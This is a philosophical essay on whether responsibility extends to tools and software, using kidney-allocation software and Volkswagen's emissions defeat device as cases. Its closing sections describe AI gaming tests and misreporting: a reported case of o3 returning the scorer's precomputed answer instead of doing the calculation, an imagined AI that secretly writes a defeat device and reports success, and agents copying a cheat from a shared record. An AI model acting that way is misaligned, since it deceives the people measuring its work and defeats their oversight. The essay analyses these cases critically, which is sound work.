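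In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), van Lier rejected Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders's very broad use of the word "agent", which includes earthquakes. She argued that ChatGPT needed a person's help to produce meaningful texts, since someone had to write a suitable prompt, judge the result and correct it. She therefore suggested that the agent was the person and the program together, with the person in charge. A program that works for hours after a single instruction needs less of this help, but a person still has to supply the goal.

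## The organ-allocation computer: agency shared by people and their tools

Eurotransplant distributes organs from dead donors among hospitals in Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia. About 10,000 patients in these countries are waiting for a kidney. When a kidney becomes available, a computer program ranks the patients who could receive it, and Eurotransplant offers it to them in that order. Patients ranked low may spend more years on dialysis, and some die before they are offered a kidney.

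In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist Hanson (2009) proposed that moral responsibility for the ranking lies with a whole that includes the database, the hardware and the software as well as the people involved. Most people would name only the programmers and the staff who use the program. Van Lier similarly suggested that ChatGPT and its user together form an agent, but Hanson applies the idea to tools of every kind, even a length of rope, and to moral responsibility as well as action.

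### How the ranking works

In 1967 the immunologist Jon van Rood proposed that a central office use a computer to find the patient whose tissue type best matched each donated kidney. Matching by tissue alone proved unfair. *Kidney allocation in Eurotransplant* reports that by the 1990s one patient in ten was waiting more than five years, and people with rare tissue types had little chance of a transplant. In 1996 Eurotransplant therefore adopted a system that gives patients points for a good match, for the time they have waited, and for having a tissue type that makes a good match unlikely. Children get extra priority, and another adjustment balances the exchange of kidneys between countries.

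Eurotransplant still uses this system, but it has changed some of the rules. At first, waiting time ran from the day a patient joined the list, which favoured people whose doctors had referred them early. Since 2000 it has run from the start of dialysis. Until 2010, a kidney from a donor with blood group O could go to a patient with another blood group if the tissue match was perfect. This meant that patients with group O waited longer and more of them died waiting. Eurotransplant therefore now requires the donor and the patient to have the same blood group. A separate programme, begun in 1999, offers kidneys from donors aged 65 or over to patients aged 65 or over, so a German who starts dialysis at 60 will probably wait until just after her 65th birthday.

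According to Eurotransplant's *Allocation*, a public account of the system, the list is the same whichever duty officer is on shift, and the staff can account for every step. The duty officer informs the transplant centre, and the patient's doctor decides whether to accept the organ.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson first made his case in 2008 and revised it the following year. In outline, the later version runs as follows:

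1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out.
2. The subject that carried out an act consists of everything whose participation the act required.
3. Many acts require tools, machines or animals as well as people.
4. So moral responsibility for those acts lies with the people and the things together, as a whole.

Hanson calls such a whole an extended agency and calls its responsibility joint responsibility. The opposing view, which he calls moral individualism, is that only individual human beings are responsible. When a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, an individualist says the student performed the search. Hanson says the student, the database and the computer performed it together, because none could have done it without the others.

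He defends this way of identifying the subject partly by pointing out that people have not always thought of agents as individual human beings. The Sioux healer Black Elk said that a power from the outer world cured people through him, and that he did not cure them himself. In many societies a whole clan answers for what one member does, and our own law holds companies responsible. These examples show that the individual human being is not the only possible subject, but not that every alternative is equally good. Most of us, for example, would call it unjust to take revenge on a man because his cousin committed a murder.

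Hanson's main example is a murder by two people. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Everyone would agree that both are responsible. Hanson adds that they could not have done it without the car. He accepts that responsibility requires awareness of the consequences and freedom to choose, and that only the two humans have these. But he points out that responsibility for a deed also requires the deed to have happened. Since the two people and the car together ran the victim down, Hanson concludes that the responsibility belongs to all three as a whole.

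He does not hold the car responsible by itself. He also thinks it unwise to hold computers or robots responsible in their own right, given the doubts about whether they have minds.

The same reasoning applies to good deeds. A toddler has fallen into a well. One woman climbs down with a rope around her waist and takes hold of the child, and her partner pulls them both up. Without the rope there would have been no rescue, so Hanson gives the credit to the rescuers and the rope together.

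### Notebooks, ships and seat belts

Hanson drew on several theories that place thought or action partly outside the human body. The best known is the extended mind, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. They said that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should count it as thinking when it happens elsewhere. So in their view, Otto believes that the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook.

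Clark and Chalmers set conditions so that not every object a person uses counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook counts only if he uses it constantly, can easily access it, trusts it, and has consciously accepted its contents in the past. A bus timetable that he reads once at a stop does not count.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied larger groups, such as the sailors who navigate a navy ship with charts and instruments, and the pilots in an airliner's cockpit. He called their thinking "distributed cognition" because the work, such as finding the ship's position, is spread over several people and their equipment. In *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, Kiverstein and Newsome (2012) explain that Clark thinks such a system always centres on a living organism, whereas Hutchins allows for several centres or none.

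The sociologist Bruno Latour, a founder of actor-network theory, went furthest. The theory studies people and things as members of the same networks. Timaite and Castelle explain in *Agents without Agency* that Latour counts anything that makes a difference as an actor, including a hammer, a basket or a cat. On this view, people never act alone either. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, as a police officer might. When a warning light in his car got him to fasten his seat belt, Latour said that he, the car, its engineers and the police were together making him behave morally.

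Hanson's argument depends on a test close to Latour's generous one. Clark and Chalmers's conditions make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but they might not make the murderers' car part of anyone's, because a driver who stole it that afternoon would have no settled habit of relying on it. Clark and Chalmers were also writing about Otto's beliefs, so their conditions don't settle who is responsible for his actions. In an earlier book, Clark declined to say whether agency extends beyond the body.

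### Punishment and intention

People who reject joint responsibility often point out that nobody punishes a car. Hanson replies that punishment cannot be what makes a defendant responsible, because a criminal court decides guilt before it considers the sentence. This is true, but it misses part of the objection. Many philosophers think that being responsible for a wrong means that blame would be an appropriate response. On that view, a jury that finds someone guilty has already judged that blame would be appropriate, even if it knows nothing about the sentence.

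He adds that we reward and punish many things we don't consider morally responsible, such as laboratory rats, small children and dogs. People also blame tools that work badly, such as a photocopier, without thinking them morally responsible. This undermines his remark at the start of the paper that we may well blame Eurotransplant's computers if something goes wrong, and that blame usually marks moral responsibility.

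Hanson also thinks that some punishments are directed at extended agencies. He says that when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence, it breaks up a harmful relationship between a driver and a car. But the ban stops her from driving any car, while her husband may still drive hers. If the court were punishing the driver and car together, it would be strange for the whole penalty to fall on her.

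Hanson treats intention much as he treats responsibility. Someone may wish to jump across the Grand Canyon, but she cannot intend to, because she cannot do it. Likewise, a tightrope walker can intend to walk a tightrope only if there can be a rope. He concludes that the intention belongs to the walker and the rope together, although the will comes only from the walker. Yet something can be necessary for an intention without having the intention. A man cannot intend to visit his sister unless he has one, but the intention is his alone, and she may know nothing about it.

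### Does everything a deed requires help to do it?

The murder raises a similar difficulty, because the plan works only if the victim runs into the street. His running is as necessary as the car, so if the subject of an act includes everything the act requires, the victim is part of the subject that murdered him and would share the responsibility for his own death. Hanson could not exclude the victim just because he neither knew about the plan nor agreed to it, since the same is true of the car. Nor could he include the car just because the murderers used it to carry out their plan, since they used the victim's anger too.

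*The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (Hanson, 2008), the first version of the argument, treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility and adopted a consequentialist view, which judges conduct by its results. The philosopher Ronald Giere replied in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that even a consequentialist need not assign moral responsibility to an object merely because the result could not have happened without it. The later version avoids this objection as stated, because it does not assign responsibility to the car separately. But the victim's case shows that being necessary to the result is also not enough to make something part of the responsible whole.

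It is also hard to say where the whole ends. Hanson concedes in a footnote that the murder strictly involved the petrol in the tank, the weather and the state of the road. He proposes to ignore anything that makes too little difference, such as the model of the car, or that is always present, such as gravity and oxygen. The petrol fits neither description. An investigator may reasonably leave it out because it does not help to explain the murder. But if the whole is morally responsible, we need a better reason for leaving something out than our lack of interest in it.

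### Learning systems and the nuclear button

A defender of individualism might say that the car is only causally responsible, while the people are also morally responsible. Hanson replies that this works only when we can tell who or what did which part. He describes Tierra, a computer simulation of evolution that began with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. Its descendants grew shorter, parasites appeared among them, and some of their hosts became immune, none of which the programmer could predict. Hanson argues that if a system such as Eurotransplant's came to include machine learning, we would eventually be unable to separate the contributions of its parts and could only hold the whole responsible.

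The points system that Eurotransplant describes does not fit this condition, because people chose its rules and the staff can trace each result back to them. When a system learns, being unable to work out who contributed what is a serious practical problem, but it is no reason to blame the people and their tools as a single whole. If two boys throw stones and nobody can tell whose stone broke the window, that uncertainty does not make the stones partly responsible.

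Hanson anticipates the complaint that the difficulty is only practical, and replies that we treat a person in the same way. Her genes, upbringing, training and passing impulses all contribute to what she does, and we hold the whole person responsible because we cannot separate them. This comparison overlooks another reason we hold her responsible. She can consider what she is about to do, decide against it, and explain herself afterwards. A weather forecaster and a computer together can do this only through the forecaster.

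Hanson thinks another advantage of joint responsibility is that it explains why a person's responsibility grows when she uses more dangerous tools. A father warns his daughter to be careful when she learns to ride a bicycle, and warns her more seriously when she learns to drive. Later she becomes President of the United States and can order a nuclear attack. Hanson says an individualist cannot explain why her responsibility grows, because she is the same careful person throughout. On his account, it grows because the woman on a bicycle, the woman in a car and the woman in command of nuclear weapons are three different extended agencies.

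But an individualist can explain it by what the woman can cause and foresee. A cyclist can knock somebody over, whereas a president can destroy cities and knows it. This explanation also works when the tool stays the same. The woman has to take more care when she cycles past a school as the children are leaving than when she cycles across an empty field. The extended agency, a woman on a bicycle, is the same in both places, but she could hurt more people near the school.

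Hanson admits he is giving the word "responsibility" a new meaning. He hopes that people who think of themselves as parts of larger wholes will take better care of one another, their technology and the environment, but he offers no evidence that they would. Timaite and Castelle report the opposite worry, which the sociologist Monica Casper raised in 1994, that treating things as agents may draw attention away from the people who should answer for them. For instance, a hospital might tell a disappointed patient that "the system" put him ninth.

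*Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* asks whether extended agents in general bear responsibility in addition to individuals or in place of them. If the group made up of the two murderers and their car is responsible in addition to the murderers themselves, then each murderer is as guilty as before, and it is unclear what including the car achieves. If the group is responsible in place of them, each murderer can pass some of his guilt to a group that includes a car. Hanson presumably means the first, since he says everyone would agree both murderers are responsible.

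### Brey's moral factors

Hanson is right that tools, which discussions of ethics often neglect, can affect how well people fare. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, tries to keep this point without making tools part of a moral agent. He uses the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a morally important result or influences how people behave. Speed bumps, surveillance cameras, laws and people can all be moral factors. Only people can be responsible, including for the factors they create or leave in place.

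Brey distinguishes intentional from accidental factors. A speed bump and a pothole may both slow a car, but only the speed bump was put there to do so. He also distinguishes positive factors, which support a moral principle, from negative ones, which work against it.

Eurotransplant's history shows how useful these distinctions can be. The waiting-time rule was an intentional factor, meant to ensure that nobody waited for ever. Its side effect of rewarding early referral was presumably accidental, as was the harm that the old blood-group rule did to patients with group O. The remedy in both cases was to change the rules, which required knowing only what they did. Blame concerns people, so to assign it we would want to know who set the rules, when they learned of the deaths among group O patients, and how soon they could have acted. We can answer these questions without treating the program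 as part of a responsible agent.

Brey thinks that calling artefacts moral agents would also hide an important difference between how we can deal with them and how we can deal with people. We can redesign a speed bump or dig it up. We can likewise lock people up, but we usually begin by giving them reasons. A surgeon who thinks the points system undervalues a certain kind of match cannot persuade the program, but she can try to persuade the authorities. Researchers have proposed giving more weight to one group of tissue markers, and national authorities have rejected the proposals.

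Some tools influence people more deeply than a rope or a points system does. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* (Heersmink, 2016) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. An ultrasound scan shows the foetus as a separate individual and may reveal a heart defect or signs of Down syndrome. The parents then face a decision they would not otherwise have had to make. Verbeek concludes that moral agency is distributed between people and technology. Brey can describe the scanner as a moral factor that influences behaviour and still say that the decision is the parents'. A related view, triadic agency, holds that users, designers and artefacts produce results together but only the humans supply intentions.

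### Who acts when Otto uses his notebook?

Otto's notebook is more plausibly part of an agent than the murderers' car is, because Otto depends on it in nearly everything he does. Heersmink thinks it is part of one. He defines an agent as something that can form intentions and carry them out. Intentions arise largely in the front part of the brain, but we don't call only that part the agent, because forming intentions and acting on them takes a whole living body. Heersmink sees no reason why an agent can't also include objects outside the body. A blind man who has used a cane for years feels the kerb with it without thinking about the cane, and Otto uses his notebook just as naturally.

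Heersmink does not think every group of people and tools is an extended agent. Giere had argued that in a scientific laboratory only the people are agents, not the laboratory as a whole. Heersmink agrees about many laboratories, because they have no central agent whose intentions the whole system carries out. By the same reasoning, Eurotransplant's ranking system, with its doctors, programmers, duty officers and national authorities, would probably not be an extended agent, although it is Hanson's opening example.

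Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, accepts that the notebook may be part of the system Otto thinks with, but denies that it is part of the agent. She argues that an autonomous agent must experience itself as the source of its actions. Following a later argument by Chalmers, she holds that information is conscious only if it is directly available to whatever controls a person's behaviour as a whole. Otto's notes are not directly available in this way, because his eyes and brain must process them first. She concludes that neither consciousness nor autonomous agency extends to the notebook.

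She also imagines that Otto commits a crime and can remember it only by consulting his notebook. If the agent were Otto together with his notebook, it seems we would have to punish both, and Otto without the notebook would be a different person. Tomczyk finds this absurd, but she admits that such consequences only give us a motive to look for an argument against extended agents and are not themselves an argument.

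Her main argument could exclude too much. If the agent includes only what is directly involved in consciousness, it leaves out Otto's hands and perhaps much of his brain. Tomczyk answers that a self has no location. It is a property that arises from a physical system as a whole, so it makes little sense to ask whether it stops at the skull or the skin. This avoids excluding Otto's hands, but it also makes it harder to say that the notebook is outside him. She can still make the simpler point that Otto is aware of deciding and the notebook is not.

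That point concerns autonomy in the philosophical sense of self-government, which Tomczyk separates from the question of what it takes to act at all. Her conclusion is therefore compatible with Heersmink's claim that Otto and his notebook together carry out his intention to visit the museum. It is a more serious problem for Hanson, because blame usually presupposes someone who could have considered the act and refrained. In *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), Tomczyk later argued that systems containing humans as parts could count as autonomous agents only if agency is based on self-maintenance, as in Barandiaran's account, rather than on intention.

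Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza give a moral reason for counting some devices as part of the agent. They describe a woman who wears a necklace that makes an annoying noise whenever she drinks alcohol. One evening it fails and she gets drunk. They think it would be unfair to judge her as if she had never relied on it, and that treating the necklace as part of her explains why. Tomczyk agrees that we should make allowances, but points out that the woman herself decided to wear the necklace and to drink. We make similar allowances for someone who oversleeps because her alarm clock broke, without supposing that the clock was part of her.

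### Devices that change what we can expect of a person

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) ask how devices that use artificial intelligence could affect a person's fitness to be held responsible. They call a device an "AI-extender" if it does a substantial part of someone's thinking but has no independence. An example is the navigation app of a taxi driver who uses it to get around the city expertly and would be lost without it. They regard the driver and the app as one extended agent, but a person and a robot working together as two agents.

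On their account, a moral agent can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to do it. They imagine six people, each with a device that strengthens or weakens one of these capacities. The devices are hypothetical, though much of the necessary technology exists.

Mari has a severe personality disorder and cannot control her impulses until she starts wearing a shirt that helps her. Reko, who has no such difficulty, gets an app to organise his busy life, and it gradually takes over his daily choices. Riku often upsets people without noticing because he cannot read their emotions. He wants to respond better, and a helmet that recognises expressions and tones of voice lets him. Jari buys a device to improve his memory, but it gives him vivid false memories, and he begins to base moral decisions on them. Lisa is depressed and knows what she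 ought to do but cannot bring herself to start, so a pump gives her a chemical lift at the right moment. Sari lets a device make difficult moral decisions for her and finds she no longer cares about doing right herself.

Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the devices make Mari, Riku and Lisa responsible in situations where they were not before, and take responsibility away from the other three. They find Lisa's case the least certain, because motivation is harder to supply than information about somebody's face.

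They also notice that we tend to treat the two groups differently, although people in both depend on a device. Riku's helmet seems to be part of the person we hold responsible, whereas Reko's app seems to be something outside him that interferes with his choices. Telakivi and colleagues suggest that the agent includes whatever provides the capacities that make it a moral agent. The helmet provides such a capacity and the app suppresses one, so only the helmet is part of the agent.

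This reverses the order of Hanson's argument. Hanson first identifies the subject of an act and then holds that subject responsible, whereas Telakivi and colleagues first ask what makes someone fit to be held responsible and then draw the boundary of the agent accordingly. Their approach excludes petrol and the weather from the agent, but it cannot use the boundary to explain why someone is responsible, because the boundary already depends on what makes someone responsible. It is also awkward for devices that work only some of the time. If Riku's helmet misclassifies a colleague's grief as boredom one afternoon, it would be strange to say that the helmet was part of him in the morning but not in the afternoon.

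In practice, it may matter little which side of the boundary a device falls on. If the helmet misleads Riku, we will want to know whether he had reason to distrust it and whether its makers had tested it properly. Reko's responsibility depends partly on whether he knew the risks when he started using the app and whether he could still give it up. Giving it up may be hard, because people can come to depend on such devices and lose the skills they have handed over. If the app drops his son's football match from the calendar, Reko may not have chosen to miss it, but he may still have to answer for letting an app decide such things.

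## The Volkswagen emissions software: can an artefact do wrong?

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that misled the authorities by cutting emissions during official tests and letting them rise again on the road. We naturally say that the cars cheated. If that is literally true, the software did something wrong, and it might bear some of the blame.

### From the laboratory to the courtroom

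In an official emissions test, a driver follows a set schedule of speeds with the car on rollers, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 2015 that Volkswagen's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the software adjusted valves and catalytic converters so that the exhaust was clean enough to pass. According to *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018), the software switched this equipment off in ordinary driving, possibly to save fuel or improve performance. Emissions then rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. Such a mechanism is a "defeat device" under American law.

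Volkswagen has paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation (Euronews, 2025). Cases against individuals have taken longer. In 2023 a court fined Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, and gave him a suspended sentence after he admitted what Fortune (2025) called fraud by negligence. By May 2025 no court had convicted a more senior executive.

That month the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The most senior of the four, the head of development for the VW brand, got the lightest sentence, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal*. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany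 Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. During the trial the four accused one another and, above all, the former chief executive Martin Winterkorn. According to heise online's *Emissions fraud*, they saw themselves as scapegoats for failures higher up.

Winterkorn faced charges of fraud and market manipulation. In July 2025 the court provisionally ended his trial because he was too ill, though it could resume if he recovers, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). In October 2026 an appeal court in Celle ruled that a shareholder-approved 2021 settlement between Volkswagen and Stadler over his liability was ineffective, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

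The verdicts of 2025 are still under appeal. A fifth fraud trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reported seven defendants the day before, but Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported six. The charges include knowing about the illegal software and failing to stop the production and sale of the cars.

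### An agent at a chosen level

No prosecutor has charged the software, and Johnson and Verdicchio knew of nobody who held it responsible. Yet some philosophers think a program can be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that this requires neither a mind nor free will. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on which features we choose to observe, a choice they call the "level of abstraction". They imagine three people discussing a vehicle. A collector says it has had only one owner, an amateur mechanic says the engine is not the original, and an economist says the spare parts are expensive. All three may be right, because each describes the vehicle at a different level.

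At a very abstract level, anything with causal agency counts as an agent, even an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders think this level leaves out too much, so they add three criteria, which rule out the earthquakes van Lier objected to. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

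A mechanic might describe the defeat device in terms of sensor readings, valves and exhaust. Described this way, the software is interactive, since the readings affect it and it affects the exhaust. Its autonomy is doubtful, because it usually changes mode in response to a stimulus, such as a changed reading when the driver turns the wheel. The one possible exception is the count of how long the engine has been running, which goes up by itself. If a clock is enough for autonomy, the device is autonomous in a very weak sense.

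The device fails the test of adaptability because its rule for switching the emissions controls on and off stays the same however many journeys the car makes. Moving between its two modes changes the device's state but not the rule.

An inspector with only a probe in the exhaust would see less than the mechanic. To her, the car would seem to change its emissions of its own accord, so at her level of abstraction it would be autonomous. But if she tested it ten more times, it would do the same thing each time, so she would see no sign that it was learning. By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, then, the defeat device is probably not an agent, and so not a moral agent either, however much harm it did.

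A defeat device that learned would be a better candidate. Floridi and Sanders illustrate learning with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, she removes a bead for each move it made, and if it wins, she adds some of the same colour. After enough games it never loses.

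Someone who watches a long series of games sees Menace improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But looking inside the boxes shows that Menace always follows the same rule, drawing a bead and then adding or removing beads according to the result. At that level it is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

On Floridi and Sanders's account, a defeat device that learned would be an agent to a regulator who couldn't read its code, but a mechanism to the carmaker's own engineers. If the carmaker then published the code, the device would stop being an agent to anyone who read it. Floridi and Sanders think some levels of abstraction suit a given purpose better than others. This makes their account awkward to apply to wrongdoing, because an investigator who wants to know who did wrong has every reason to read the code, and at that level the software is not an agent. The account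 works better for large neural networks, where reading the millions of numbers inside explains very little and watching the system learn may be more informative.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent as long as its actions can cause good or evil. They imagine watching two figures, H and W, on a hospital's security video. Both take in information about a patient, revise their procedures based on past results and choose a treatment. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the video doesn't show which is which, so Floridi and Sanders think we should count both as moral agents.

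They separate accountability from responsibility to avoid concluding that we should blame software. An agent is accountable for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, so that praise or blame would make sense. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing walker is the source of a good outcome, but to the dog the search is a game. On this view, Oedipus is accountable for his father's death but not responsible for it, because he did his best to avoid killing him.

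They also propose a way of measuring an artificial agent's conduct. We choose a quantity that we can calculate from what we observe, and we set a limit. The agent is good as long as the quantity stays within the limit, and evil if any of its actions exceeds it. For a learning defeat device, the obvious quantity would be

r = measured emissions / legal limit

and the device would be good if r never rose above 1. In the laboratory it never did. On the road it reached 40. So an inspector who observed only laboratory tests would have to call the device good, which is just what its makers wanted her to think. The measure is useful only if somebody has already chosen the right things to observe.

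The hospital example is persuasive because W and H do so much that a doctor does. But "accountable" here means only that the agent was the source of something good or bad, whereas in ordinary speech people who are accountable have to explain themselves. When an artificial agent does evil, Floridi and Sanders suggest repairing, isolating or deleting it. These are sensible things to do with bad software, and we can do them without first deciding that the software is a moral agent. Brey could recommend the same steps for what he calls a negative moral factor.

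Their better argument is about cases where it is hard to hold a person accountable. Large teams write software, often using components bought from elsewhere, and programs sometimes write other programs. If we identify the software as the source of the harm, we can at least do something about it. That leaves open whether the designers are still responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues that designers keep a strong moral responsibility for what a program does, even if it changes its own programming and becomes highly autonomous.

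### Moral entities that are not moral agents

The ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), holds that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She starts from a version of the standard account of action, in which the mental states that cause the outward event must include an intention to act. She adds that the event must affect someone it can help or harm.

The defeat device has nearly all of this. Its internal states cause it to send signals to the valves, the exhaust becomes dirtier, and people breathe it in. According to Johnson, it lacks mental states, in particular an intention to act. She illustrates the importance of intention with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires. Both think a woman named Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. Only John forms the intention to stop her, and he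 shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents. Some computer systems behave unpredictably, which might seem to give them a kind of freedom, but she replies that we cannot know whether their unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters. If we cannot know, her reply supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that computers are moral agents. The weaker claim is enough for the defeat device, because its behaviour was predictable and so the argument from unpredictability does not apply to it.

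Johnson's more original claim is that a program has a kind of intentionality, although it has no intentions of its own. It has this because a designer made it to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and a user set it to work. She compares it to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Nobody who designed or laid the mine intended to kill that child, and none of them was near when it exploded. Still, we cannot explain why an explosive was in the field, or why a footstep set it off, without mentioning what those people intended, whereas we can explain a rock's fall without mentioning anyone's intentions.

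What a program's behaviour means also depends on people. A defeat device registers a steering angle and changes a valve setting. This is cheating only because legislators set limits, officials test cars and buyers rely on the results. If an engineer ran an identical program on a private racetrack where no emissions rules applied, it would cheat nobody. Human cheating also depends on rules, but Volkswagen's engineers, unlike the device, could understand the rules they were breaking.

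Johnson agrees with Floridi and Sanders that it would be absurd to blame software and a mistake to treat it as morally neutral. They disagree about whether we should ever assess a program separately from the people who made and used it. Johnson thinks any level of abstraction that leaves those people out is wrong for questions of moral agency. She seems to be right in the Volkswagen case. A description of the device alone can show that it ought to be replaced, but not why anyone made it, and we cannot say what was wrong with making it without knowing why.

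### User, designer and artefact

Johnson and Verdicchio developed this idea into an account they call triadic agency. When people use technology to reach a goal, three parties produce the result: a user, a designer and an artefact. The user is whoever commissions the artefact, who may not be the person who later operates it. The user gives the task to the designer, who accepts it and makes an artefact to achieve the goal. The artefact then helps produce the result.

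At Volkswagen, top management was the user, the engineers were the designers, and the defeat device was the artefact. Management wanted a car that performed well and also met the EPA's standards. The drivers were not users in this sense, because they had not commissioned the device and were also deceived by it.

Management and the engineers had different intentions. According to management, the engineers realised that the engines could not meet the standards without costly improvements, did not dare to say so, and added the device on their own initiative. If that is true, top management may not have intended to break the law. But management acknowledged that it had set both goals. It had also created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure, which Johnson and Verdicchio think helped trigger the fraud.

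They say that all three parties share the agency behind the fraud, since it could not have happened if any one of them had been missing. Unlike Hanson, who assigns responsibility jointly to people and things, they hold that only people can be responsible. They can therefore say that the device contributed to the fraud without excusing anyone.

The roles of designer and user fit the company less neatly than the description suggests. The managers whom the court convicted in 2025 stood between the board and the programmers. Hadler, for example, was a designer because he carried out the goals of those above him, and a user because he gave tasks to those below him. A large company contains a long chain of such triads, in which one person can hold both roles. This need not count against the account, since Johnson and Verdicchio offer it as an aid to tracing responsibility, but we cannot find the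 guilty person just by asking who the user was.

### When an AI invents the cheat

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen has replaced its engineers with an advanced AI that designs software. Management tells it to make the car pass the EPA test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports that it has succeeded, and the car passes easily. Later the EPA discovers that the AI has written a defeat device much like the original, but this time no human thought of it.

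The AI is now the designer, but Johnson and Verdicchio deny that it has intentions, so in their view it cannot be malicious, negligent or responsible. Management does have intentions, so they ask what it was thinking when it handed over the task. They also consider an earlier triad, in which management commissioned the AI and human software engineers built it. Management may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. It may instead have asked for one that would respect the law, and the engineers ignored the request. Or the engineers may never have asked whether the system would be used where legal rules applied. All these questions are about people, but Johnson and Verdicchio do not say who would be guilty, because that would depend on the facts.

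They also imagine a superintelligent machine that sets the goal, designs the solution and carries it out, with no human in any of these roles. Even then, they say, we should trace events back to the people who built the machine or gave it its powers. Those people's distance from the events might make it hard to hold them responsible, but not impossible, at least for negligence.

They give two reasons for restricting responsibility to human beings. First, they claim that machines lack intentions, but admit they cannot prove that a computer could never have them. Second, they argue that we hold people responsible to influence their behaviour, so responsibility should fall on those who can prevent harm. The second reason is weak on its own, because a program trained by reinforcement learning also changes its behaviour when its designer penalises it, and nobody would call the program responsible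 on that account.

Their conclusion about management doesn't depend on either reason. Suppose the AI did have intentions, as a human engineer would. A manager who told a human engineer to pass the test by any means, and made it clear that she didn't want to hear about difficulties, would share the blame for what he did. So management may be responsible for the AI's cheat whatever we decide about the AI's mind.

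### When nobody foresaw it

Management is harder to blame if it neither wanted nor expected a cheat. Because people make machines, tracing events back will always lead to a person, but that person may have done nothing wrong. For example, we don't blame the designer of a bridge that collapses in an earthquake stronger than anyone had reason to expect.

Johnson considers a case close to this one, in which a program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns better methods as it goes. After a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because they took a risk by releasing something whose behaviour they could not foresee, and they should have been careful.

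That is convincing for a program built to break into computers, since its purpose was already bad. For a program with a harmless purpose, whether it is convincing depends on how likely trouble was. Someone who lets a strange dog loose in a school playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if she could not foresee which one, because she should know that strange dogs sometimes bite. Similarly, management is responsible even if it did not foresee a defeat device in particular, if it should have known that an AI with a test to pass may find a way round it.

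In 2018 a manager could perhaps have pleaded ignorance of this. Since then, AI agents have often cheated without being told to. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a program that would do a calculation as fast as possible. The program o3 wrote skipped the calculation, found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, and returned that. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten.

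This closely resembles the defeat device, because in both cases the result looked good only to the people measuring it. The important difference is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote the trick into the software themselves, whereas nobody told o3 to look for the answer. o3's reply to METR does not prove that the model intended to deceive anyone, for the reasons Hattiangadi gave about fluent talk, but it does make the cheat hard to describe as a simple misunderstanding of the task.

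A company can also set many agents to work together, and some may then learn to cheat from others. Suppose a carmaker's agents keep a shared record of their attempts, and one of them gets a car through the emissions test with a hidden switch. Agents that would not have found the trick alone could then read about it and copy it.

Johnson and Verdicchio say that Volkswagen's management created the fear of failure that helped to trigger the fraud. The carmaker in this example might behave better and reject the first cheat as soon as it was discovered. But the other agents could still learn the trick from the record. If some of them used it anyway, we could not trace their cheating to management's tolerance of it.

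Agents like these would satisfy Floridi and Sanders's criteria much better than the defeat device does. They would exchange information with one another, take several steps without a new instruction, and change how they worked after reading what others had done. As with Menace, someone could object that the underlying model stays the same and only the text it receives has changed. Even so, an observer might predict the group's next actions better by finding out which agents had read about the trick than by studying the model's code.

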